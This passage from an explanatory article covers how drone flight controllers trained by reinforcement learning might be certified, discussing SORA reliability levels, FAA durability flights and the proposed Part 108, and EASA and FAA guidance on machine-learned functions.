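| I | 1 in 10 | 30 |
| II | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| III | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| IV | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| V | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| VI | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million |

The 20 outdoor flights in *Quadrotor Navigation using Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* lasted under five minutes in total, less than 0.3% of the 30 hours for the lowest level. A large operator can accumulate flight hours much faster. If Amazon's flights average ten minutes, 6,000 a day with unchanged software add up to 30,000 hours in a month.

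Under SORA, operators can rely on testing, design standards, procedures and, at the lower levels, their own declarations. The targets apply to the whole operation, whatever kind of controller flies the drone.

The US FAA has used "durability and reliability" flights to certify smaller drones. *Finding of No Significant Impact/Record of Decision* (FAA, 2022) covers such flights by Amazon at Pendleton. An applicant for a type certificate must fly the drone throughout its stated flight envelope, including the most adverse combinations of conditions such as weight, wind and temperature. No failure may cause a loss of control or an emergency landing outside the planned recovery area. The applicant must also test all software that affects safety and track changes to it. The Matternet M2 received its US type certificate this way in 2022.

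An RL policy could in principle pass these flights, because they test how the aircraft behaves and do not require anyone to explain the network.

In 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, a rule for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. Manufacturers would declare that their drones meet FAA-accepted standards instead of obtaining a type certificate for each design. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association cited the crane collisions as a reason for caution. Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* reports that delivery companies are expanding ahead of the rule.

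### Requirements for machine-learned functions

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published more specific guidance on machine learning in 2024. A developer has to define the operational design domain, which is the full set of conditions in which the learned function should work. For a landing policy, the domain might include winds up to 8 m/s, rain, dust and a half-charged battery. The developer must then show that the training and test data represent those conditions, and that the function performs adequately on data that was not used to train it.

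The 2024 guidance covers supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data. EASA left RL for later work. RL is difficult to assess partly because the policy's own actions determine which states it visits, so there is no fixed set of training data to inspect. The guidance is also limited to systems that assist people or share tasks with them, so a delivery drone that flies itself would probably fall outside it even if its policy had learned from labelled examples. In November 2025, EASA began turning the guidance into formal specifications.

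The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety is less detailed and sets no failure rate or test for a learned flight controller. It distinguishes systems that stop learning before entering service from those that keep learning in use. Most RL flight policies belong to the first group, because their developers fix the network's weights after training. Hadjiloizou and colleagues' canyon drone would belong to the second, because its policy learned while it flew. Evidence gathered before one of its flights would therefore describe an earlier version of the policy than the one in control at the end.
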